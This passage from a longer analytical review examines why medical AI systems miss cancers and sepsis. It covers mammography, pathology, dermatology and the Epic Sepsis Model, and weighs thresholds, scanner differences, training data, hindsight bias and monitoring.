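*Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* concerns an operation in which the surgeon removes skin in stages and checks each stage under a microscope for remaining tumour. The model came from Gothenburg, Sweden, where it missed one of 113 tumours. At Radboud it missed more tumours but raised fewer false alarms (1.0%, compared with 6.1% in Gothenburg). It also separated tumour slides from tumour-free slides less well at Radboud, with an AUC of 0.919 compared with 0.998 in Gothenburg,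 so a general drop in scores does not fully explain the misses. The missed tumours scored only slightly higher than tumour-free slides, and lowering the threshold would have recovered few of them without causing many false alarms.

The expert who reviewed the 22 slides found the tumour clearly detectable in 16, so a better model might have caught those. The investigators suggest adding slides from other hospitals to the training data, but they have not yet tested this. At a third hospital, in Helsinki, the same model missed five of 41 tumours. These were very small and often hidden in scar tissue or folds, and the experts also found many of them difficult to identify, so adding slides may not work for both hospitals.

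### Missed breast cancers in Korea

The most detailed review of missed breast cancers is a 2025 study in *Radiology* by a team at Korea University. The team ran the commercial program Lunit Insight MMG on mammograms from 1,082 women with 1,097 cancers, and the program missed 154 of the cancers, or 14% (Yee, *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*). The team counted a cancer as missed if the program did not mark its exact location, so the figure can include women whose mammogram the program marked in the wrong place.

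Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the program had missed, classified each cancer as "actionable" or "under threshold", meaning not visible enough to act on. They judged 95 of the 154 missed cancers (62%) to be actionable. The "under threshold" label is unrelated to the program's decision threshold, so a lower setting would not necessarily have caught the other 59.

Readers who knew about the misses then attributed 56 to dense breast tissue, 22 to a position outside the usual area of breast tissue, 12 to a distorted tissue pattern and five to faint calcifications. These numbers add up to 95, so the readers apparently gave one reason for each actionable cancer. The Radiological Society of North America's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* confirms that the program was more likely to miss cancers in dense tissue or outside the usual area. Density is therefore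 more than a guess made in hindsight. However, it could lower a cancer's score slightly or hide the cancer completely, and a lower threshold would be useless only if the cancer were completely hidden.

The miss rates by cancer type are some evidence against a simple shortage of training examples as the cause. The program missed 17.2% of hormone-receptor-positive cancers, 14.5% of triple-negative cancers and 9% of HER2-enriched cancers. Sung Eun Song, one of the investigators, told RSNA that the hormone-receptor-positive type makes up about 70% of all breast cancers. Unless the training data were very unusual, they contained more cancers of this type than of any other. Song's explanation is that hormone-receptor-positive cancers tend to look subtler, while HER2-positive ones often have calcifications that are easier to detect.

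The program gives each mammogram an abnormality score, which the team recorded, but neither Yee nor RSNA reports the scores of the missed cancers. Yee shows the mammogram of a 42-year-old woman with a 1.1 cm tumour, which all three radiologists considered suspicious. The caption attributes the miss to a low abnormality score and to dense tissue covering the tumour. Since the program marks only what scores high enough, calling the score "low" adds no information without the number. The calculation used for the hip fractures is also impossible here, because every woman in the study had cancer, and working out how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause requires data from women without it.

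### When the label does not identify the cause

Some teams sort missed cases into fixed categories, which makes the cases easier to count. In *Algorithm-assisted diagnosis of Hirschsprung's disease*, Greenberg, Samueli and colleagues (2024) tested a program that searches bowel tissue for ganglion cells, a type of nerve cell. If a child has none in part of the bowel, the diagnosis is Hirschsprung's disease. The program scores each possible cell from 0 to 1 and shows a pathologist the best candidates in sets of three images. The team counted a miss whenever the pathologist was certain that a set contained ganglion cells but the program had scored it below 0.3.

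At the Tel Aviv hospital that had supplied the original training data, the program missed three of 667 sets (0.4%). At three other Israeli hospitals, it missed 112 of 1,557 (7.2%). The team attributed 75 of those 112 misses to technical problems such as poor staining or focus, and 35 to "missing sensitivity". They attributed none to unfamiliar tissue and could not explain the other two. They defined missing sensitivity as giving a low score to a real ganglion cell, which doesn't explain why the program missed those 35 sets.

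The technical label is more informative, but it does not establish which remedy is needed. False alarms were less common at the other hospitals (0.6% of sets, compared with 3.4% in Tel Aviv), and Greenberg and colleagues concluded that Tel Aviv's cut-offs were not adequate elsewhere. The same misses could therefore be due to staining, training on one hospital's slides, or an unsuitable cut-off. The team had already fine-tuned the program on two cases from each of the other hospitals, which improved performance by less than 1%. When the program missed some cells, it could usually show the pathologist others. With its help, and occasional advice from an expert, the pathologist misclassified only one of 125 cases in which ganglion cells were present.

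Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, describe a more formal panel that reviews cancers missed by DERM, a system that assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. The study covers two NHS hospital trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk, England, from July 2021 to October 2022. DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics, employs some of the authors, and two authors with company email addresses wrote the first draft.

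DERM labels a lesion with the most dangerous condition whose threshold it reaches, even if a harmless condition is more likely. It calls a lesion benign only if the lesion reaches none of these thresholds. When DERM misses a cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert review the photographs, the patient's details and the tissue report. They can conclude that the lesion should have been excluded from DERM, that there was another technical problem, that the cancer looked unusual, or that the AI performed badly. This last category covers both a model that cannot recognise a lesion and a threshold that is too high. To distinguish these causes, the panel would need to report how far each missed cancer fell below the threshold and how many benign lesions scored higher than it did.

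DERM classified three of the 19 rare skin cancers in the study as benign. Two were deposits of melanoma beneath the skin with no visible change on the surface, and the panel judged them unsuitable for the service. The third was a marginal zone lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, which had visibly changed the skin. DERM has no label for lymphoma, so it could have referred this patient only by mistaking the lymphoma for something else. This is plausibly a gap in the training data, but the evidence comes from a single patient.

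### A new version and a second reader

These three misses happened under the first version of the software, which the company replaced with a second in April 2022. The table combines the results from both trusts.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions with a final diagnosis | 5,344 | 3,227 |
| Share of these that were cancers | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Cancers labelled as one of the three main skin cancers | 871 of 902 (96.6%) | 246 of 248 (99.2%) |
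| Lesions needing referral that DERM called benign | 134 of 2,117 (6.3%) | 123 of 1,018 (12.1%) |
| Benign lesions that DERM called benign | 48.4% | 72.8% |

Version B did better on both cancers and benign lesions. A new threshold alone could not have achieved this if the patients had been the same. Version B labelled the two remaining cancers as Bowen's disease, an early form of skin cancer, so it still referred them. But among lesions that needed referral, it labelled twice as large a share as benign. None of these 123 lesions was a confirmed cancer, so they must have been conditions such as actinic keratosis, which can develop into cancer. For these milder conditions, the change looks like the effect of a higher threshold.

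The comparison has another weakness. The share of lesions that were cancers fell by more than half in the second period, so the two versions assessed different mixes of patients. Running both versions on the same stored photographs would show how much of the difference came from the software. Thomas and colleagues do not describe what the company changed between versions, so even that test would not show whether new training or new thresholds caused the difference.

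During the study, a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every patient whom DERM had marked for discharge. There were 3,344 such patients, and the dermatologists overturned the decision for 1,317 of them. Twelve of these patients turned out to have skin cancer. All twelve were among the 583 overturned decisions under version A. Finding none among the 734 under version B is encouraging, though it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. (Thomas and colleagues give the rate for version A as 1.2% in their discussion, but that is the West Suffolk figure. For the two trusts together it is 2.1%.)

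The article does not report how many of the twelve cancers the panel assigned to each cause. There may also have been other missed cancers. The second reader agreed to discharge 2,027 patients, and a missed cancer in this group would become known only if the patient came back. None had returned with a cancer in the same lesion when the article was written, but Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that patients may seek help elsewhere. They conclude that the evidence supports removing the second reader. Trials can test whether that is safe, but hospitals that remove the second reader would lose the check that found these twelve cancers.

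### What reviewers know when they judge a miss

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how obvious an outcome was once it is known. A specialist who knows that an image contains a tumour will keep looking until they find it, and may then struggle to believe that anyone could have missed it. This can make missing a faint tumour seem like a serious failure of the model.

The Korean radiologists did not know which cancers the program had missed, which kept them from judging it too harshly or too kindly. But all the women in the study had cancer, and a radiologist who knew this would have had a reason to search harder than usual. A rough check shows no sign that this greatly inflated the share of missed cancers that the review judged actionable, which was 62%. Song told RSNA that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the program missed, so they had found about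 two thirds, which is close to the review's figure. The check is imperfect because the cancers in the two groups may not be the same and RSNA does not explain how the team measured the radiologists' misses.

The expert who judged 16 tumours at Radboud to be clearly detectable already knew that each slide contained a tumour the model had missed. The same study shows that such knowledge can affect a verdict, because pathologists changed their original verdict on five slides after the model disagreed with it. They had overlooked a tumour on two of these slides, one from Gothenburg and one from Radboud, and had labelled three tumour-free slides from Radboud as tumour. A fairer test would mix the missed slides with detected tumours and tumour-free slides, then have experts review them without knowing which is which.

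Hindsight can also affect whether a case is counted. Staff in the skin cancer service had considered the two melanoma deposits suitable for DERM, and the panel disagreed only after the diagnosis. The published exclusions include lesions under nails or hidden by hair, but not lesions beneath the skin, although a rule against lesions that need staging may have applied. Thomas and colleagues report both cases openly, but a hospital that left such cases out of its figures would overstate the system's sensitivity among its patients.

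Another simple check would be to have two panels assign causes separately and compare their answers. None of these studies reports doing this. It would be particularly useful for the medical algorithmic audit, because Liu and colleagues themselves warn that failure modes and effects analysis can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

### Incident reports and recalls

A missed case may also be reported to a regulator. The FDA publishes reports of adverse events involving medical devices and records of recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product. Thomas and colleagues note that manufacturers must report certain incidents and monitor their products after sale, but regulators in Britain and the United States do not specify which performance data manufacturers must collect, how often to collect them or how to analyse them.

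An investigator would need the score, the threshold and the software version from an incident report to work out why the system missed a patient, but the person who files the report may not have them. In Poitiers, the workstation showed only "no findings", so a doctor could have reported the missed bleed accurately but left out the score, which an investigator would need most.

A reader would also need to know how many similar patients the system had assessed. Suppose the only record of DERM's errors were twelve incident reports, one for each cancer the second readers caught, and the reports didn't give the software version or the number of patients assessed. Nobody could tell that all twelve came from a version no longer in use, or that the system had assessed thousands of patients in the meantime. The number of reports also depends on how often people notice and report misses. If reports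 fall after an update, the software may have improved, or staff may have stopped reporting.

A recall shows that someone found a problem worth correcting, but the correction may involve a new model, a new threshold, both or neither, as when reports fail to reach the archive. A recall notice could help identify the cause of a miss if it described exactly what changed and gave results for the same cases before and after the correction.

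The safety organisation ECRI (2026) ranked the use of AI in diagnosis first among its ten patient safety concerns for the year. It warns that AI systems without strong safeguards and clinical oversight can increase the risk of missed, delayed or wrong diagnoses. ECRI based the ranking on scientific literature, safety events and questions from its clients, so it reflects expert concern, not a count of missed patients. In its announcement, ECRI mentions gaps and biases in training data as a source of unreliable results but does not mention thresholds.

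Two other items on ECRI's list affect how reliable incident records are. The failure to recognise and report harm is fifth, and a culture of blame that discourages staff from reporting problems is eighth. If ECRI is right, the records will leave out many missed cases. They may be especially incomplete where a clinician reviewed the same image and agreed with the software, because reporting the software's error would mean reporting their own.

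## Breast-screening AI across scanners, sites and years

Breast-screening programmes can supply the scores and patient numbers that incident reports often lack, because they keep their mammograms and cancer registries later show which women had cancer. Researchers can run a commercial product on the stored images and compare its scores across X-ray machines, versions of the machines' software, and years.

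### Low scores on one make of scanner

In the Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the best threshold differed between three makes of scanner. The investigators ran iCAD's ProFound AI program on 22,673 mammograms taken in 2022 and 2023 by a screening programme in the canton of St. Gallen. Two radiologists had already read each mammogram without AI. Of the women's 130 known cancers, screening had detected 115. The other 15 were interval cancers, found within a year of a mammogram that had seemed unsuspicious.

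ProFound gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. The team tried a shared threshold of 23 and then a separate threshold for each scanner, choosing each threshold to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers, including interval cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
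| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity and false alarms at 23 | 90.5%, 23.1% | 90.5%, 22.4% | 65.7%, 4.6% |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at separate threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity and false alarms at separate threshold | 87.8%, 12.4% | 90.5%, 16.9% | 77.1%, 8.0% |
| Sensitivity of double reading without AI | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

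At the shared threshold, the program missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips scanners, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. It also raised far fewer false alarms on Philips, as in the earlier example of a new scanner that lowers every score. Differences between the women do not seem to explain this, because the average score was still about ten points lower on Philips after the team adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery.

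At the threshold of 16, the program caught four of the 12 missed cancers, which raised its sensitivity on Philips from 65.7% to 77.1%, still well below the 94.3% for double reading. It flagged the two interval cancers on Philips at both thresholds.

That comparison favours the radiologists, however. Most cancers were counted because the radiologists had found them, while a cancer they missed counted only if it came to light within a year. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of follow-up time in Sweden. Radiologists' sensitivity was 93% for cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, but 54% for those diagnosed within 36 months. Three AI systems all did worse than the radiologists over 12 months, but about as well over 36 months. The Swiss figures therefore probably exaggerate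 how far the program falls short of double reading. They are a better guide to the difference between scanners, since the same bias affects the results from all three scanners.

The low scores on Philips images could also mislead radiologists. A score of 23 or more put a mammogram in the top 5% on Philips machines but only in the top 23.5% on Siemens machines. Half of the screen-detected cancers on Siemens machines scored 75 or more, so a radiologist used to those images might dismiss a suspicious Philips image with a score of 28, which is typical for a cancer on a Philips machine.

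### Comparing the ROC curves

With separate thresholds, sensitivity was 10.7 percentage points lower on Philips than on Siemens. But the AI also flagged only 8.4% of the Philips mammograms, compared with 12.9% on Siemens and 17.2% on GE. Flagging fewer mammograms would have meant less extra work for the screening programme, but it also accounts for part of the lower sensitivity on Philips. A fair comparison of sensitivity has to hold the false alarm rate the same across manufacturers.

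The published figures allow a rough version of this comparison. A threshold of 16 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on Philips, so lowering it cannot gain more percentage points of sensitivity than it loses in specificity. At the Siemens false alarm rate of 12.4%, the program could therefore have caught at most 28 of the 35 Philips cancers (80%), compared with 87.8% on Siemens. By the same reasoning, at the Philips false alarm rate of 8.0%, it could have caught at most 82.4% of the Siemens cancers, compared with 77.1% on Philips.

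The ROC curve for Philips thus looks somewhat lower than the one for Siemens, by at least eight points at one false alarm rate and by at most five at the other. This difference is uncertain because Philips had only 35 cancers, so each one changes the sensitivity by almost three points. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of 77.1% is 59.9% to 89.6%, which includes the Siemens figure. The investigators also had too few cancers to choose thresholds on one part of the data and test them on another, so the results with separate thresholds are probably a little too good, especially for Philips and GE, which had the fewest cancers.

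Lowering the Philips threshold from 23 to 16 caught four more cancers and added about 190 false alarms, or roughly 50 for each cancer. Eight cancers remained unflagged, and lowering the threshold further would have added at least 164 false alarms on average for each additional cancer caught. The shared threshold was clearly an error for the first four cancers, but catching the other eight probably required a better model or different images.

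### Whether the training data were to blame

The Swiss investigators suspect that the model saw too few Philips images in training. iCAD has not published details of its training set, but one of its executives told the team that the set contained about 6 million images from more than 100 sites, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This is consistent with the suspicion, but the Philips share is unknown, and even 5% would be 300,000 images. Manufacturers can disclose more. *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening* lists the five makes of machine that supplied training images for MammoScreen, another mammography product, and Philips is among them.

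The Swiss investigators mention other possible causes, including image quality, how the women were positioned, and whether the program receives raw images or images processed for display. Each site used only one scanner at a time, so a difference between sites could look like a difference between scanners. One site changed its scanner during the study. Comparing that site's scores before and after the change would be a fairer test of the scanner's effect, since the staff and the local population would have stayed much the same.

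Schurz and colleagues found that all three of their AI systems separated cancers from healthy cases better on Philips images than on GE images. This counts against the idea that something is missing from Philips images in general, and makes a problem specific to ProFound more plausible. But the Philips images came from one Swedish region and the GE images from two others, and the systems' results also differed significantly between the two GE regions, so scanner make was evidently not the only influence.

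A direct test would be to train the same model with and without one manufacturer's images. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) did this for breast density in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*. They trained one model on Hologic images, one on GE images and one on an equal mixture of Hologic, GE and Siemens, then tested all three on images from each manufacturer. An equivalent experiment on cancer detection would show how many misses a gap in the training data causes. The Swiss team could not do this because they had no access to iCAD's model. The low scores alone cannot show whether the model's training data lacked Philips images.

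### A threshold based on images from 2016

In London, a threshold based on old images led to the opposite error. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system at 12 sites in two NHS screening services. The system assessed 9,266 women between November 2023 and February 2024, but its results did not affect their care.

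The team set and reset the threshold in steps:

1. They chose a threshold for each service from older mammograms, dating mainly from 2016, aiming for the highest sensitivity that the service could cope with.
2. They ran the system for about two weeks and counted how many women it would have recalled for further tests. Most diagnoses were not yet available, so this recall rate had to stand in for accuracy.
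3. They used the new scores to choose a higher threshold. The target was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above that of the first human reader. They also wanted fewer than 2.5 times as many cases to need arbitration, in which further readers settle a disagreement.
4. They began a new period of monitoring.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
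| First reader's recall rate, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Service 1 met the recall target, but at Service 2 recall remained more than five points above the first reader's. Kelly and colleagues report that in the second period cancer was more common and human readers recalled fewer healthy women than in the first, particularly at Service 2. Because both the women and the comparison readers had changed, the threshold does not fully explain the fall in recall.

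Newer machines probably contributed to the original error. Kelly and colleagues' larger study of older mammograms covered 115,973 women at five services. In that study, the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. The team suggests that a new threshold can compensate for moderate changes, but that large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

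The AUC for each breast was 0.98 in both the older and the newer data, which suggests that the threshold was the problem. However, the newer data contained only 73 cancers, all diagnosed within three months. A cancer that the readers overlooked would usually have counted as healthy, or as a false alarm if the system had flagged it. The choice of follow-up greatly affects measured sensitivity. In the study of older mammograms, sensitivity at the same thresholds was 91.3% for screen-detected cancers alone and 54.1% for all cancers found within 39 months. The unchanged AUC is therefore good evidence about cancers that radiologists find, but weak evidence about those they miss.

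### A software update in Aberdeen

Researchers in Aberdeen had found a similar problem with a different product. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested Kheiron's program Mia on 55,916 mammograms taken between 2016 and 2019. All came from the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, a mammography system on which Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia. At the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women. Its AUC was 0.95, so the likely cause was a threshold that was far too low.

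The team gave Kheiron 16,204 mammograms to choose a threshold for the site, and the company proposed 0.2938. When the researchers plotted recall by month, it jumped on individual machines at different dates. The jumps coincided with an update of the X-ray machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed. Monthly recall ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the update and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's results showed no comparable change.

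Kheiron therefore set a separate threshold for each version, 0.2712 before the update and 0.4319 after it. On 45,444 mammograms not used to choose them, these thresholds reduced the AI's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%, or about 16,000 fewer women. Sensitivity for screen-detected cancers fell from 98.3% to 91.4%, so the AI missed 26 of 303 cancers instead of 5. Few screening programmes would refuse that exchange, but the correction caused 21 additional misses. The first reader missed 42 of the same cancers while recalling only 5.4% of the women.

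An update that lowered scores would have been more dangerous. The recall rate would have fallen, readers would have had less work, and the missed cancers would have been found only months or years later.

Such differences in software are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found several versions of Hologic's software in use at the same time in the United Kingdom, and variations in other settings that are likely to affect how images look. The audit also warns that developers have probably trained their AI systems on older images that differ from current ones.

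### Choosing images for setting a threshold

A site that wants its own threshold has to set it using a sample of mammograms, and an unsuitable sample can considerably worsen the AI system's performance. Schurz and colleagues tested this by deliberately using unsuitable samples. They set each threshold so that the system would find as many cancers as double reading, then applied it to the images it was supposedly meant for.

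| Mistake in the sample | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Philips images used for GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images used for Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Healthy women from early years, cancers from late years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Women with the densest breasts left out | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |

These are relative changes, and each range covers the three AI systems. Using the wrong manufacturer's images had the largest effect. In this Swedish data, a threshold that suited Philips was too high for GE, the reverse of the Swiss result. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a particular make always needs a lower threshold. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* similarly warns that applying one threshold to density models' raw outputs could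 produce inconsistent results across manufacturers.

Leaving out the women with the densest breasts is an easier mistake to overlook. There were so few of them that their absence did not significantly change the AUC, but it moved the threshold enough to raise false positives by about a third.

The sample does not need to be very large. Schurz and colleagues compared a full year of screening, about 40,900 examinations, with a sample of 5,201. The sample included all 867 examinations with cancer and about five healthy ones for each. After they weighted the healthy examinations to match their true share, the sample gave estimates similar to those from the full set. A small programme would still struggle to find enough cancers. In Aberdeen, Kheiron had only 97 to set the threshold for the newer software, even after the researchers supplied 35 extra cases.

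### Why recall rates can hide missed cancers

Recall rates are available within days, whereas it can take years to learn about missed cancers. But in screening, healthy women make up nearly all recalls:

recall rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate.

If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, sensitivity is 90% and the false alarm rate is 7%, the system recalls about 77 of every 1,000 women. If sensitivity halves to 45%, it recalls about 73. The two London services together screened roughly 1,000 women a week, and at that volume chance alone commonly moves the weekly number of recalls by eight or more. Nobody could tell from a few weeks of recall rates that sensitivity had halved.

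A low recall rate can still reveal a scanner that lowers all scores. The difference between 5.0% on Philips and more than 22% on the other Swiss scanners would be hard to overlook. Recall rates are much less informative when the model gets worse at separating cancers from healthy cases. If a programme kept adjusting its threshold to hold the recall rate steady, the system could look stable while missing more and more cancers.

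Another weakness of the London rule is that it ties the system's recall rate to the first reader's. If readers start recalling fewer women and miss more cancers as a result, the rule will raise the AI threshold. The system might then miss some of the cancers that a second opinion is supposed to catch.

Measuring sensitivity directly takes longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing AI with human readers to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of interest. At the detection rate in their London study, that means screening about 19,000 to 25,000 women, which would take the two services combined four to six months. Results for a single scanner or ethnic group would take longer still, and counting interval cancers would add as much as three years, the usual time between screens in the UK.

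### Realigning scores without diagnoses

Roschewitz and colleagues' method of matching scores by rank is a quicker way to correct for a new scanner because it requires no diagnoses. In the Swiss data, with Siemens as the reference machine and a threshold of 37, the method would flag about 12.9% of the Philips mammograms, the same share as on Siemens. The reasoning used for the ROC curves gives a rough estimate that this would catch 27 or 28 of the 35 Philips cancers, compared with 23 at the shared threshold. The method assumes that cancers are about equally common on the two machines, and known cancers were (6.1 and 6.3 per 1,000 mammograms).

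Rank matching also changes the scores radiologists see, so that a given score means roughly the same thing on every machine. With separate thresholds, a typical cancer imaged on a Philips scanner would still score 28. In one of Roschewitz and colleagues' examples, realignment reduced the calibration error on an unfamiliar scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference machine.

The team also simulated changes over time. In one simulation a new scanner gradually replaced an old one, and in another a software update made the images sharper. Each week, the method used the previous two weeks of images to recalculate its correction separately for each scanner. Without correction, sensitivity and specificity drifted far apart, but the method kept them close, as intended. The result is only moderately reassuring for a case like Aberdeen, because a real update may alter images in more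 complicated ways than added sharpness.

Realignment does not change the order of a scanner's scores, so if Philips images really do cause ProFound to score some cancers like healthy cases, those cancers will still rank among healthy cases afterwards. Roschewitz and colleagues also advise against automatic correction when nobody knows why the scores have moved, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can look for other causes. Without that check, the method could hide a deterioration, just as a programme could by always resetting its threshold to keep the same recall rate.

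### How the threshold shapes recall and workload

Differences in threshold also make published results hard to compare. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. Three of the studies chose the threshold to match a human reader's specificity, and four used the manufacturer's or the model's own setting. Two, like the Swiss study, chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity on their own evaluation data. The review rightly describes the combined figure as the average of nine different questions, and it rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

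Results for recall were just as mixed. Among six studies that compared reading with and without AI, recall fell by about a fifth in a Danish programme and an American practice, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme, and did not change significantly in the other three, including the Swedish trial MASAI. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change appears to depend on the threshold and on how programmes settle disagreements, "not on the algorithm". The comparison does not justify ruling out the algorithm, because the programmes also used different products, readers and screening methods, and the effects of these differences cannot be separated from the effect of the threshold.

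Better evidence comes from changing only the threshold of a single system. The review cites a Swedish study of 429 interval cancers in which investigators ran AI on each woman's previous mammogram. They estimated that the system could reduce the rate of interval cancers by 19.3% with a threshold that would recall 10% of women, and by 11.2% with one that would recall 4%. The stricter threshold would recall 60 fewer women per 1,000 but lose about two fifths of the estimated reduction in interval cancers. Both estimates assume that doctors would have found each cancer that the system flagged.

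Workload also depends on the threshold. Studies in the review by Ciurescu and colleagues reported that AI could reduce the number of readings by 38% to 63%. In a programme where low-scoring mammograms get one human reader instead of two, raising the cut-off for a second reader saves more time but leaves more cancers to a single reader. Ciurescu and colleagues therefore treat the saving as something the programme chooses, and do not average it across studies. A manufacturer that advertises a reduction in workload should also state the threshold and how many cancers are missed at it.

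The review recommends that programmes keep a fixed set of their own past mammograms with known outcomes, and test the system on it whenever the AI software or the X-ray equipment changes. This would work well for a new version of the AI. It would not have detected the problem in Aberdeen, where the update changed only new images, so the old ones would have received the same scores as before. After a change of equipment, a programme needs to test the system on mammograms from the new machine or software version. The review also proposes monitoring the distribution of scores continuously, which would include these mammograms within weeks, provided the programme looks at each machine separately.

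## Sepsis and other risk models before and after an update

An AI system normally scores a mammogram once, but some hospital systems rescore the same patient every few minutes. They use the electronic health record to estimate the risk that the patient will soon become seriously ill. Many are designed to detect sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious.

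### A score that changes during the stay

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, an American supplier of health record software. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' observations and medication. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score that reaches the hospital's threshold triggers an alert.

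A single patient can have hundreds of scores, and the measured accuracy depends on which ones the evaluation includes. Doctors often begin treating suspected sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, and their orders appear in the record. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. An alert that follows counts as a correct prediction but doesn't help, because the doctor has already decided to treat the patient.

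Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared each patient's highest score up to a given moment with the hospital's threshold of 6. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

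| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert in the last row barely changed the probability that a patient had sepsis. However, that row may slightly understate the model's performance. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and had far more chances to reach a high score. This difference alone can lower the AUC, even below 0.5.

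### Could a lower threshold have repaired version 1?

Hundreds of American hospitals were using version 1 when a University of Michigan team published an independent test in 2021. The team examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and excluded scores from after the onset of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported. Staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The study originally gave this number as 15, which *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely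 antibiotics.

The calculation used for the missed hip fractures shows whether a lower threshold would have helped. It estimates *m*, the probability that a missed patient scores higher than a random patient without the condition. The table compares version 1 with Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. The sensitivities, specificities and AUCs come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

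| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1, Michigan | 6 | 33% | 83% | 0.63 | 45–53% |
| Deterioration Index, seven hospitals | 54 | 24% | 98% | 0.80 | about 74% |
| Deterioration Index, same hospitals | 41 | 50% | 91% | 0.80 | 60–69% |

Lowering the threshold could not have fixed the model, because the missed sepsis patients scored about the same as patients without sepsis. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of sepsis cases would also have flagged about 64% of the other patients. Only 8% of flagged patients would then have had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

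The Deterioration Index missed an even larger share of its cases at a threshold of 54, but most of the missed cases scored well above the typical healthy patient. Lowering the threshold to 41 doubled the sensitivity and raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 9%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many extra alerts the staff can handle.

Version 1 may have performed poorly partly because of how its training data were labelled. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained on such labels learns to detect the sepsis that clinicians already recognise, at the time they recognise it. Training on more examples labelled the same way would not have solved this.

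Michigan's result was typical of the model's performance elsewhere. Patel and colleagues calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65 from 11 sets of results, including values between 0.54 and 0.72 from nine other hospitals. The two lowest values came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Such patients often have abnormal test results without sepsis, which plausibly makes it harder to distinguish those who have sepsis from those who don't.

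### Version 2 in use

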